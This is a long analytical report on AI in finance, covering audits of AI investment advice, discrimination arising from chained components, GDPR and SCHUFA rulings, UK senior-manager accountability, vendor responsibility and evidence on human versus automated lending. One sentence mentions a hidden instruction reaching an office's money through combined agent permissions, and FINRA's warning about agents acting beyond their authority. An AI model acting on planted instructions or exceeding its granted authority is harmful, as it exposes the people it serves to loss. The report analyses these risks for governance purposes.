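An adviser can pick sensible investments for a client who does not have the cash to buy them. In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) argue that evaluators should check whether a recommendation would work as an order before looking at returns. They score three properties separately. Validity is the share of runs in which the advice breaks none of the rules on cash, fees and holdings. Stability measures whether the adviser gives the same advice when asked again. Agreement measures how closely the choices match those of a fixed reference policy.

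The researchers prepared 120 scenarios, ten variants of each of twelve types, and fixed the client's holdings, cash and permitted investments in advance. They wrote five simple programs to act as the adviser. One followed all the rules, and each of the others had a built-in fault, such as overspending or citing facts that were not in the scenario. Each program ran five times on every scenario, producing 3,000 recommendations.

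An evaluator who looked only at agreement with the reference policy would have preferred a program that often broke the rules. The program with the highest agreement, at 0.94, gave valid advice in only 58% of its runs. In the other 42%, it chose the same investments as the reference policy but still broke a rule. The program that obeyed every rule had slightly lower agreement, at 0.92.

Barbieri and colleagues built this program to fail, so the 42% does not estimate how often real AI systems fail. It shows only that an adviser can agree closely with a reference and still often be unusable. Matching the reference may also have had little value. In a test on share prices from January 2021 to June 2026, holding equal amounts of 17 shares returned 22.8% a year, while the researchers' own weighting returned 20.7%.

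They also tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, on 24 scenarios they designed to be difficult. The broker charged $2.50 for each $1,000, or part of $1,000, in an order. One $900 order therefore cost $2.50, but two $450 orders cost $5 in total. Each model tried every scenario three times with each of three prompts.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5, valid runs | Opus 4.8, valid runs |
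|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 60% | 53% |
| The task and the rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| The task and the results of the fee arithmetic | 100% | 99% |

All of GPT-5.5's invalid runs with the first prompt came from arithmetic errors. It split orders in ways that raised the fee, or placed orders so small that the fee exceeded 1% of the money. Opus 4.8 often named investments without giving amounts.

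These percentages are a poor guide to what a bank would see today, because both companies have released stronger models since and the researchers gave the models no tools, while a bank would normally supply at least a calculator. Many of the mistakes would also have cost the client only a few dollars. Both models needed an ordinary program to do the sums, not better judgement about shares, and explaining the rules to them hardly helped. A bank can build such a program around any model.

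The same kind of program can catch more serious mistakes. In another of the study's examples, the most attractive share, with a quality score of 90, belonged to a group of companies that already made up 23% of the portfolio. Buying it would have raised that figure to 30.7%, above the portfolio's 20% limit. The program chose an industrial company with a score of 84 instead. A test based only on picking the most attractive share would have marked the one scoring 90 as correct.

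### Parts that pass separately and fail together

AI recommendations often come from a chain of components, and a bank may test each component separately. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, presents a constructed example in which every component passes its test but the bank still breaks its own rule on equal treatment.

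Two groups of loan applicants are equally creditworthy, but the bank is less certain about one group because its members have thin files (short credit histories). Each component gives an applicant the score μ − λ*s* + ε, where μ is the estimate of creditworthiness, *s* is the uncertainty for the applicant's group, λ sets how heavily the component penalises uncertainty, and ε is random error. The component approves everyone whose score reaches its threshold. It must pass a consistency test, which requires that two applicants with the same score and circumstances get the same decision.

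Every component always passes this test because it applies the same threshold to everyone. But the penalty lowers the scores of applicants with thin files, so fewer of them reach the threshold.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that true creditworthiness is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, the threshold is 60, and there is no random error. The penalty is 5 points for an ordinary file and 20 for a thin one. Applicants with ordinary files then need a true creditworthiness of at least 65, which 35% of them have. Applicants with thin files need at least 80, which only 20% of them have. The approval rates differ by 15 percentage points, so if the bank allows a difference of at most 10, it is breaking its own rule even though its decisions are perfectly consistent.

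The mathematics is correct, but the example does not need several components, because a single model with the same penalty would pass the same test and create the same gap. The test is at fault because nobody compared the approval rates. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result "deliberately modest".

A problem can also arise only when components are combined. Suppose an application has to pass an identity check, a fraud check and a credit model. Each passes thin-file applicants at 90% of the rate for everyone else, which meets the bank's minimum of 80%. But together they pass thin-file applicants at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the rate for others. Only a test of the whole chain would reveal this, and the components may well have different owners, none of whom has been asked to test it.

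Permissions can combine in the same way. In the invented revenue office, each agent's permission was reasonable on its own, but together the three let a stranger's hidden instruction reach the office's money.

The assumptions and doubts in an analysis can also disappear as it is passed along, even when every step is done competently. Hill (2026) calls this qualification attrition in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, and describes a careful analyst, an AI system that summarises the analysis accurately, a manager who turns it into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. In the case of the removals company, an analyst might write that the risk is 6% as long as the biggest customer stays, but the senior credit officer might see only the 6%.

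Hill offers a plausible theory but has no data on how often this happens. A bank can check for it with little effort by comparing the first analysis with what the approver read in some approved cases. The condition about the biggest customer can be preserved in one line or buried in a forty-page report, so the summary's length is not the issue.

### Evidence, permission and acceptance of risk

Tests of whole orders and whole chains would give the bank better evidence, but it needs more than evidence. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI agent. The method calls for evidence that the system and its controls work, for permission under the law, contracts and the organisation's own policies, and for an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. The paper states that "none of these conditions establishes the others".

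Suppose that software for closing money-laundering alerts wrongly closes 2 in every 1,000 during testing, a lower error rate than that of the bank's analysts. The bank may still lack permission to use it, for example because its own policy says that only an analyst may close an alert. If the bank changes the policy, somebody has to decide whether the remaining errors are tolerable. At 100,000 alerts a year, about 200 that needed investigation would not get it. The testers can count these errors, but they have no authority to accept them on the bank's behalf. An executive with that authority cannot use it to waive a contract or a law.

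Cuneo and colleagues apply their method to a fictional bank that wants an assistant to help customers understand and pay their bills. The bank already has working payment systems and identity checks, but it has not shown that they work with the assistant. It also has no tests designed for the assistant and no way to control what it can access. The bank therefore authorises engineers to build and test the assistant, but not to release it to customers.

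Even after successful tests, the assistant could pay only bills the customer had approved individually. Each approval would cover a particular payee, amount, currency and date, and the payment system would reject the payment if any of these changed. If the bank later wanted the assistant to manage investments, it could reuse some of the technology, but it would have to decide again what the assistant was permitted to do.

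Nobody has yet tried the method in a real organisation and measured whether its decisions improved. The distinction between the conditions is better supported than the method, because different people normally control each condition. Engineers and validators produce the evidence, lawyers and policy owners determine what the bank may do, and an executive answers for the risk.

People who work with AI in finance also tend to see accuracy as a condition a system must meet before anyone considers using it. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 of them, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. They asked each interviewee to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and explain the order.

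Interviewees generally described accuracy and compliance as preconditions. Some ranked one of them low because they took it for granted. One said that the models banks allow are so stable that accuracy is a "solved problem". Ease of understanding then influenced whether staff trusted and used a tool. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explanations would not get approval. Cost and speed usually mattered less, although nobody would use a tool that took an hour to answer.

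One interviewee's team built a credit model that used unusual information, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The model performed well, but that was not enough to persuade the business staff who had to rely on it. They could not understand the team's charts of what drove its scores, so the interviewee had to translate the charts into simple categories. The bank eventually used the model and expanded its base of credit-card customers by 40%.

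A readable explanation can also be wrong. Some interviewees used language models to turn technical output into ordinary prose, and one warned that the prose may have little to do with what the model being explained used. If a bank grants permission because staff find the explanations convincing, it needs to test the explanations too.

The researchers found their interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, mostly in Europe, where the rules are strict. They used the rankings to start conversations and did not analyse them statistically. The study is good evidence of how these professionals think about deployment, but it did not examine who grants permission at their institutions.

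### Does better validation close the gap?

An experienced validator might reply that most of these problems are failures of validation. A competent validator asks what the bank will do with each estimate from a default model, tests the cut-offs, checks how the results affect customers and continues after launch. SR 26-2 supports this view, since it covers the use of models as well as their development and recommends that banks compare estimates with outcomes.

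Much of the reply is right. A validator who knew that the lender also used its model on credit lines would have tested the 20% cut-off separately. Checking complete orders would have caught the two $450 purchases. Comparing approval rates would have shown the penalty for thin files, and testing the whole chain would have produced the 73% figure. A bank that skips such tests has a validation problem, which it should fix before debating who has authority.

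But the reply relies on guidance that does not cover AI agents or much of the rule-based software around a model. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework for examiners says only that some principles of model risk management may be useful for agents. Orrick notes that the agencies also removed the detailed discussion of override analysis. Banks can continue that analysis voluntarily. A bank that stops may have little idea of what its underwriters do with the recommendations, even if its model is excellent.

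Better tests also cannot determine which errors are acceptable. Validators can report how many credit lines a 20% cut-off will wrongly close each year, but the people who run the lending business and answer for its results must decide whether avoiding defaults justifies those closures. If the validators decided, they would be setting lending policy and would later have to check their own work. Fama and Jensen's scheme assigns proposing a policy and monitoring its results to different people.

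Validation also usually happens before deployment and covers many cases, while permission has to hold for one payment from one account at a particular moment. By then, the vendor may have changed the model, or other transactions may have used up a shared limit.

A bank could still define validation broadly enough to include the choice of costs, the legal check and the acceptance of risk. The head of lending, a lawyer and an accountable executive would then have to sign the validation report alongside the validators, each for a different part of it.

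## Who must decide, and who must answer, under the law?

Few laws specify which bank employee must make a particular decision. One exception is the British requirement that a designated officer decide whether to report suspected money laundering. Otherwise, banks may divide authority among their staff much as they like, within two kinds of limit. Data protection laws restrict what software may decide about a person without human involvement. Financial regulation holds the firm, and sometimes a named manager, responsible for the outcome no matter who or what made the decision.

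The Law Commission, which proposes legal reforms for England and Wales, has stated that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them (reported in the law firm Freshfields' briefing *From assistant to decision-maker*, 2026).

### When a credit score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR covers only information about human beings, so this right protects the baker if she trades in her own name but would not protect a removals firm that is a registered company.

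A lender that buys scores from a credit agency can argue that Article 22 does not apply to it because its own employee makes the decision, while the agency can argue that it only supplies a number. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this arrangement on December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against the agency, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was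 itself an automated decision.

The Court of Justice applied three conditions from Article 22 to SCHUFA's score. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include calculating a person's ability to meet future payments. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score affected the applicant significantly even though another company turned her down.

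The Court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The lender would have to explain a calculation it had never seen, while the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so. The applicant would lose her protection because two firms had split one process between them.

The Court concluded that an agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The Court doubted that the German law on scoring was a valid authorisation and left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

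The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. SCHUFA said afterwards that its customers usually found the score important but not decisive, but whether that is true of a particular lender is a question of fact. A lender that refused 990 of 1,000 applicants with failing scores would clearly be drawing strongly on the score, while one whose staff examined the files and lent to 400 of them probably would not. A lender that has never counted how many applicants with failing scores it accepts cannot tell whether it draws strongly on the score.

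SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, while the baker's bank calculates its own, so its process is not split between two firms. But the Court looked at what the score led to rather than who formally took the last step. A bank would therefore struggle to argue that the underwriter who confirmed 3,000 recommendations in a row was making the decisions herself.

The bank's own limits on an underwriter's authority can also undermine its legal position, even when they make sense as credit policy. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The baker's underwriter cannot approve a loan that the AI has marked "decline", so her confirmation may not count as human involvement, however carefully she reads the file, unless escalation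 is easy and sometimes leads to a loan. The credit committee that sets the limit may not have consulted a data protection lawyer.

### What a refused applicant can find out

If software made the decision, the GDPR also entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she was not creditworthy. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

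The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not use either to understand or challenge the result. The agency might meet its duty by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. For instance, the baker's bank could tell the baker that the model estimated her risk at 9%, that the limit was 8%, and that one fewer late payment would have lowered the estimate to 7%.

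Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, but the Court ruled that an agency cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling its method secret. The agency must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest against the applicant's.

American law does not stop a lender from letting software refuse applicants without human involvement, but the lender has to give its reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally tell an applicant about a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. These rules also cover business loans, though the lender's duties are lighter when the business has revenues above $1 million a year.

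Under Regulation B, a lender's reasons for denying credit must describe factors it actually considered. Telling the applicant that she failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The official commentary adds that a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary also covers lenders that combine a scoring model with human judgement. The stated reasons must come from whichever part of the process the applicant failed. If the baker passed the model but the underwriter refused her because the lease on her shop was about to end, the letter must mention the lease. If the model's estimate caused the refusal, the letter must give the factors behind the estimate. An underwriter who merely confirmed the "decline" cannot substitute a more presentable reason. To write an accurate letter, the bank has to know whether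 the model or the underwriter actually decided, and routine confirmation makes this hard to tell.

These rules let an applicant correct a mistake or improve her chances next time. They do less to control who decides, because a bank can give complete and accurate reasons for a refusal that no employee has reviewed.

### How much human involvement the law requires

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, as the law firm Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* explains. These provisions took effect on February 5, 2026.

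Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as a 9% chance of default. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case or how often she must disagree with the recommendation. Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

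The bigger change concerns decisions made without such involvement. A British bank may now let software make most significant decisions about people, as long as it tells the person about the decision and lets her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health information. The baker's bank could therefore remove the underwriter from routine refusals in Britain if it gave the baker a real way to reach a person afterwards. In the EU, the refusals would first have to fit one of the three exceptions.

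British courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, because the Court of Justice decided it after Britain left the EU, though they may take it into account. They might decide that an agency's score is only an input and that the lender alone makes the decision. No British court has settled this, so a lender that relies heavily on outside scores would be unwise to assume that the courts will follow SCHUFA or that they will depart from it.

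The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member countries have had to apply since November 20, 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. When a lender's assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision. These rights apply even if the decision was not fully automated, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee confirm it. The baker could not use the directive because she wants the money for her business.

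The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anything has gone wrong. It classes AI as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness, except when firms use it to detect fraud, or if it assesses risk and sets prices in life and health insurance. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must build it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines.

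The institution that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An analyst who spots a faulty model but needs approval from three committees to switch it off lacks the authority to oversee it effectively. A bank could comply by giving a named employee the power to suspend automated refusals immediately, and requiring someone more senior to approve turning them back on.

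The EU has postponed those duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. Even then, they will not require a person to approve every refusal. The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. A bank could satisfy the AI Act with a supervisor who watches a thousand automated decisions and can intervene, yet still break the GDPR if no exception allowed it to automate those decisions.

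Researchers have tested the assumption behind all of these laws, that a person can improve on the software's decision or at least catch its mistakes.

### The manager who answers

British regulators rely mainly on a different kind of rule, which lets the firm divide the work but makes individuals responsible for it. Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime after the 2008 financial crisis because it was frustrated that senior bankers could plead ignorance of what had happened below them. The regime has covered banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019.

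A senior manager, such as a chief executive or chief risk officer, needs a regulator's approval before taking the job. The firm must state in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened. To do so, the regulator must prove that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Lawyers call this the "reasonable steps" test.

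Suppose the baker's bank also makes personal loans, and a faulty data feed leads its software to treat missing records as missed payments. The software wrongly refuses 400 applicants over two months, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) decides that the bank has broken the regulator's rules on avoiding foreseeable harm to customers. The executive responsible for personal lending did not write the software and saw none of the applications. She can still be held personally responsible, but not on the basis of the error alone.

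The FCA would ask what she knew or should have known. She would have a reasonable defence if she had approved clear limits, made someone responsible for the data feed and received weekly refusal rates that did not reveal the fault. If the refusal rate doubled in the first week and she did nothing, her defence would be much weaker, even though the software and the 400 refusals were the same.

The regime also requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure they delegate their responsibilities to "an appropriate person" and effectively oversee how that person carries them out. The drafters had human subordinates in mind. Software is not a person, so a manager cannot satisfy the rule by showing that the software was appropriate. On the safest reading, she still needs a competent employee between herself and the AI, even if that employee approves no individual decisions.

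The regime already covers such employees in trading. Its "certification" part applies to staff who rank below senior managers but could cause significant harm, and the firm itself must certify that they are fit for their jobs. These staff include people who approve the use of a trading algorithm or a material change to one. The regime has no equivalent category for people who approve a lending model or a tool that closes money-laundering alerts, though some of them will need certification for other reasons.

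The rules also do not assign AI to any particular senior manager. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists this among the main uncertainties for firms, which have to work out the responsibilities themselves. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks the largest banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. But that manager answers for how the bank checks its models, and may have no control over how the lending department uses them.

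In another briefing, Addleshaw Goddard points out that senior managers in charge of credit applications, insurance claims or complaints may answer for outcomes that AI increasingly produces. If the firm uses AI widely, several of them could share responsibility. At the baker's bank, the head of lending might answer for the 8% cut-off, the chief operating officer for the software that sends the letters, and the chief risk officer for the validation. This division is sensible as long as each manager knows where their part ends, but the overlapping answers British firms gave in the 2024 survey suggest it can also leave everyone expecting someone else to act.

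American brokers have a comparable duty to supervise. Rule 3110 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees them, requires each broker to have a system, with written procedures, for supervising its staff and business. The broker must put a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, in charge of each type of business. A principal must review the broker's securities transactions, but does not have to examine each one in detail if the broker uses a reasonable method to pick out the risky ones.

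The SEC can also punish a supervisor who fails to reasonably supervise someone who breaks securities law. The supervisor has a defence if the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and the supervisor followed them and had no reason to think they were failing. This is close to the British test, but it applies to supervising "another person". An AI agent is not a person, so the statute fits best when an employee behind the agent did something wrong.

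FINRA reminded brokers in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, it warned that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended. It left firms to decide where to place human checks.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on more specific guidelines, which would make the board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk. Institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it, including how much autonomy the AI has. Removing the baker's underwriter would therefore itself be a reason to review the rating, unlike under the American guidance SR 26-2.

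Guidelines of this kind are not legally binding, but the Singaporean regulator considers how well an institution follows them when assessing the institution's risks. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of the largest economies, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. The Board cannot bind firms either, so national regulators would have to turn its practices into rules or supervisory demands before a manager could face a penalty for ignoring them.

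### How much assurance is enough?

The FCA has long held that Britain needs no special rules for AI in finance. *AI in asset management*, by the accountancy firm Buzzacott, reports that the FCA reaffirmed this position in June 2026. A month later, in its press release on the Mills Review, the regulator called its reliance on the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty "critical" to keeping up with the technology. The Consumer Duty requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers.

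When the Bank of England and the FCA asked about AI in 2022, firms mostly agreed that existing governance and accountability rules were sufficient, according to the Bank's *FS2/23* (2023). The main attraction of rules about outcomes is that they do not go out of date when the technology changes. For example, nobody had to amend the reasonable steps test when banks moved from scoring models to agents.

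A manager who has to pass the test knows that she will answer for the software, but not how much checking would be enough. For example, she may not know whether to insist on testing each update from the vendor or whether a quarterly sample would do. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported that legal experts had called on the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures.

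The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, took up the complaint in January 2026. It said the "wait-and-see" approach of the government and regulators exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what level of assurance senior managers need when AI could cause harm.

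The FCA's own Mills Review partly agreed in July. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that the Review found the framework sound but under strain. Freshfields attributes the strain to AI decisions that can be hard to understand and models that can change over time. Both make it harder for the regulator to identify who was really responsible, and for a manager to exercise "meaningful human control" or prove that she did. The Review also doubted that having a human in the loop is a safeguard in itself, since reviewers need the right information and the ability to question the output.

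The Mills Review changed no rules. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expected the Senior Managers Regime to stay the same, with clarification to follow on how it applies to autonomous AI.

The FCA offered some clarification on October 19 with *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from its supervision, its contacts with industry and firms' experiments in its AI Lab. According to a Latham & Watkins briefing published as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the document concentrates on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (the ability to keep services running during disruption). Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. A press alert in Wraight's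 *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarised the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in an opinion column, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, that the examples reveal little about what the regulator expects. He advises firms that could face enforcement, so he has a professional interest in certainty, but his complaint is understandable. Examples of good practice show a manager what the FCA likes without showing the minimum she must do to avoid blame.

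The FCA went further on November 24 with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms must be able to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and what controls they need in real time and under stress. The manager needs to master these subjects. A chief risk officer who cannot say which actions an agent may take without approval, for example, has not done enough.

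The same page covers agents that customers bring to their own accounts. Firms have to establish how customers authorise transactions and whether customers understand how much authority they have given an agent, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). The FCA's separate advice to consumers mentions approving each transaction or letting the agent work within preset limits. Banks face the same choice when they give their own software authority to act.

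The FCA has good reasons not to set a precise minimum. What is reasonable for a tool that drafts emails would be reckless for one that releases payments. A fixed list of tests would be out of date within months, and some managers would stop thinking once they had completed it. The firms that complain about uncertainty have also repeatedly told regulators they do not want AI-specific rules.

But leaving the level of assurance open also creates problems, because managers may make decisions that don't reflect the actual risk of an action. A cautious manager may insist on a human signature for every action because a signature is easy to show to a regulator, even if the person signing has no time to read anything. A bolder manager may approve too much and hope that the FCA agrees later.

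Past cases usually clarify broad legal tests like this one, but regulators have fined very few senior managers under the regime. The FCA could publish worked examples that end in a verdict. It might describe an invented lender whose software wrongly refused 400 people, list what the responsible executive had approved, read and ignored, and say whether those steps were reasonable. This would require no new rule and would answer the Treasury Committee's question about assurance more directly than a collection of good practices.

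### When the model belongs to a vendor

A financial institution remains responsible for complying with the law when it buys a model. Albu reports that the FCA, on its agentic AI page, holds firms and their senior managers responsible for compliance whether they build a system or buy it. An American lender that refuses credit must give accurate reasons even if it bought the score. FINRA also applies its supervision rules to technology that brokers get from outside suppliers.

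An executive can be fined personally for failing to oversee a supplier of ordinary software. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, run by a supplier owned by TSB's Spanish parent company. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed and supervised the outsourcing adequately. He had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

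Abarca did not operate the supplier's systems, and the supplier had told TSB that it was ready, but the regulator still expected him to test that assurance. This should concern firms that buy AI from vendors, since most of the British firms surveyed in 2026 relied mainly on their vendors' assurances. The FCA's October publication also warned about overreliance on AI providers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

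Vendors can also have legal duties. The Court of Justice made SCHUFA, a vendor, answer directly to the people it scored. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to build it so that people can oversee it, and the bank will have to choose the people who do. A bank that sells or labels such a system as its own, or substantially modifies it, can become the provider and take on the heavier duties of that role. Anyone planning to fine-tune a bought-in credit model should first ask whether that would make the bank its provider.

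British regulators also have powers over "critical third parties", which are suppliers the Treasury designates because so many firms depend on them. According to Freshfields, regulators can restrict such a supplier's services to financial firms if it breaks their rules. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Designation would let regulators deal with a failure that hits many banks at once, but each bank would still be responsible for its own customers.

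A bank cannot transfer a senior manager's duty to the regulator by contract, though a contract can make the vendor pay for some losses. The manager therefore needs terms that let the bank examine the model's behaviour, learn about changes before they take effect and refuse an update. The Mills Review expects firms to demand human confirmation at each step of a transaction if they cannot allocate responsibility for losses caused by an outside agent. The same caution makes sense inside the bank. If the vendor will not explain what changed when the baker's estimate moved from 7% to 9%, the bank can still show the estimate to her underwriter, but it has little basis for using it to refuse her automatically.

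## Does a human with the final say make better decisions?

The law assumes that human reviewers improve decisions. Most of the evidence on this comes from lending, where researchers can compare decisions with repayments. Much of the software in these studies is obsolete, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. How people respond to a recommendation has probably changed less.

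### People or software alone

In 2013, one of the ten largest American car lenders launched software that could decide on loan applications without an underwriter. The lender randomly assigned each application to either the software or an underwriter. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared the 140,000 loans that resulted from about 2 million applications. The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters', and its borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default.

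The researchers measured profit per loan, so the result doesn't show which side earned more in total. Underwriters charged about 0.44 percentage points less interest, which may have won customers the car dealer would otherwise have sent to another lender.

In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. A bank that plans to automate the easy cases and leave the difficult ones to people therefore first has to ask why a case is difficult. A borrower with an irregular income and five existing debts is difficult because there are many figures to combine, which software does well if it has records of similar borrowers. An airline steward with a perfect credit history was difficult in April 2020 because the records did not cover a pandemic.

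Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied about 180,000 loans that the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen made between 2018 and 2022. Software decided on a noticeably larger share of loans just above certain credit scores than just below them, though the borrowers were much alike. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. Khoei estimates that afterwards, automated loans were 9.1 percentage points more likely to default within two years than loans decided by people.

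That figure is too large to take literally, because only 1.4% of all the loans defaulted within two years. Crossing one of the thresholds raised the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points, so the calculation magnifies any difference in defaults more than tenfold, including differences with other causes. The direction of the effect is more credible, because lenders that automated everything also did worse after the pandemic began than lenders that used both methods.

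Khoei finds that underwriters reacted to the pandemic by making smaller and shorter loans. But lenders shifted only a modest share of applications to underwriters, because existing staff were busy and hiring more took time. A bank that expects people to take over in a crisis has to employ and train them beforehand.

### What the reviewer knows that the model doesn't

A reviewer who starts from the software's recommendation can in principle keep its good decisions and correct the bad ones, but to overrule it she needs some reason to think her own judgment is better.

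Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested this in *Machine + Man* with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. In November 2018, the researchers gave about half of the companies, chosen at random, a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. The others still saw a fixed limit.

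Over the next two months, the companies with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than the others. The improvement came mainly from customers that were private businesses without social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with accounts. Suppliers seem to have known things about their obscure customers that Credit2B's data did not include, while the network already used public information well.

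The slider led to worse payment records among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Total orders grew faster at the companies with the slider, so some of them may have knowingly accepted late payment in return for sales. The network was no help with that choice because it predicted only whether customers would pay on time.

Two months is a short time for judging credit decisions. The platform did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers inferred them from the amounts lent. Companies in both groups already departed from the recommendations, by 62% on average, so the experiment compared more freedom with less. Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.

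A Chinese company that lends to small businesses is more like the baker's bank. From 2021 it let AI make all its lending decisions. In mid-2023 it gave those decisions back to people because the AI was refusing too many applicants after regulators capped interest rates. The AI now writes a report that recommends approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the decision.

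Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined about 18,500 loans that one company's officers approved in 2024. The officers lent more than the AI recommended, for longer and at lower rates. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and would have earned an estimated 13,377 yuan on the AI's. The officers did better than the AI in 52% of cases, but their worst decisions lost far more than their best ones gained.

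The AI's profit is hypothetical. For applicants the AI recommended refusing, the researchers assumed that the company would have lent on the AI's suggested terms, although following the AI would have meant not lending. The study therefore can't show whether the company would have been better off refusing those applicants. It also leaves out everyone the officers turned down.

It is more informative about when officers did better or worse. Officers wrote comments on their decisions, mostly about things the AI had not considered. One noted that an applicant with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. Another recorded that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. The table converts the results into yuan gained or lost per 10,000 yuan lent, relative to other loans.

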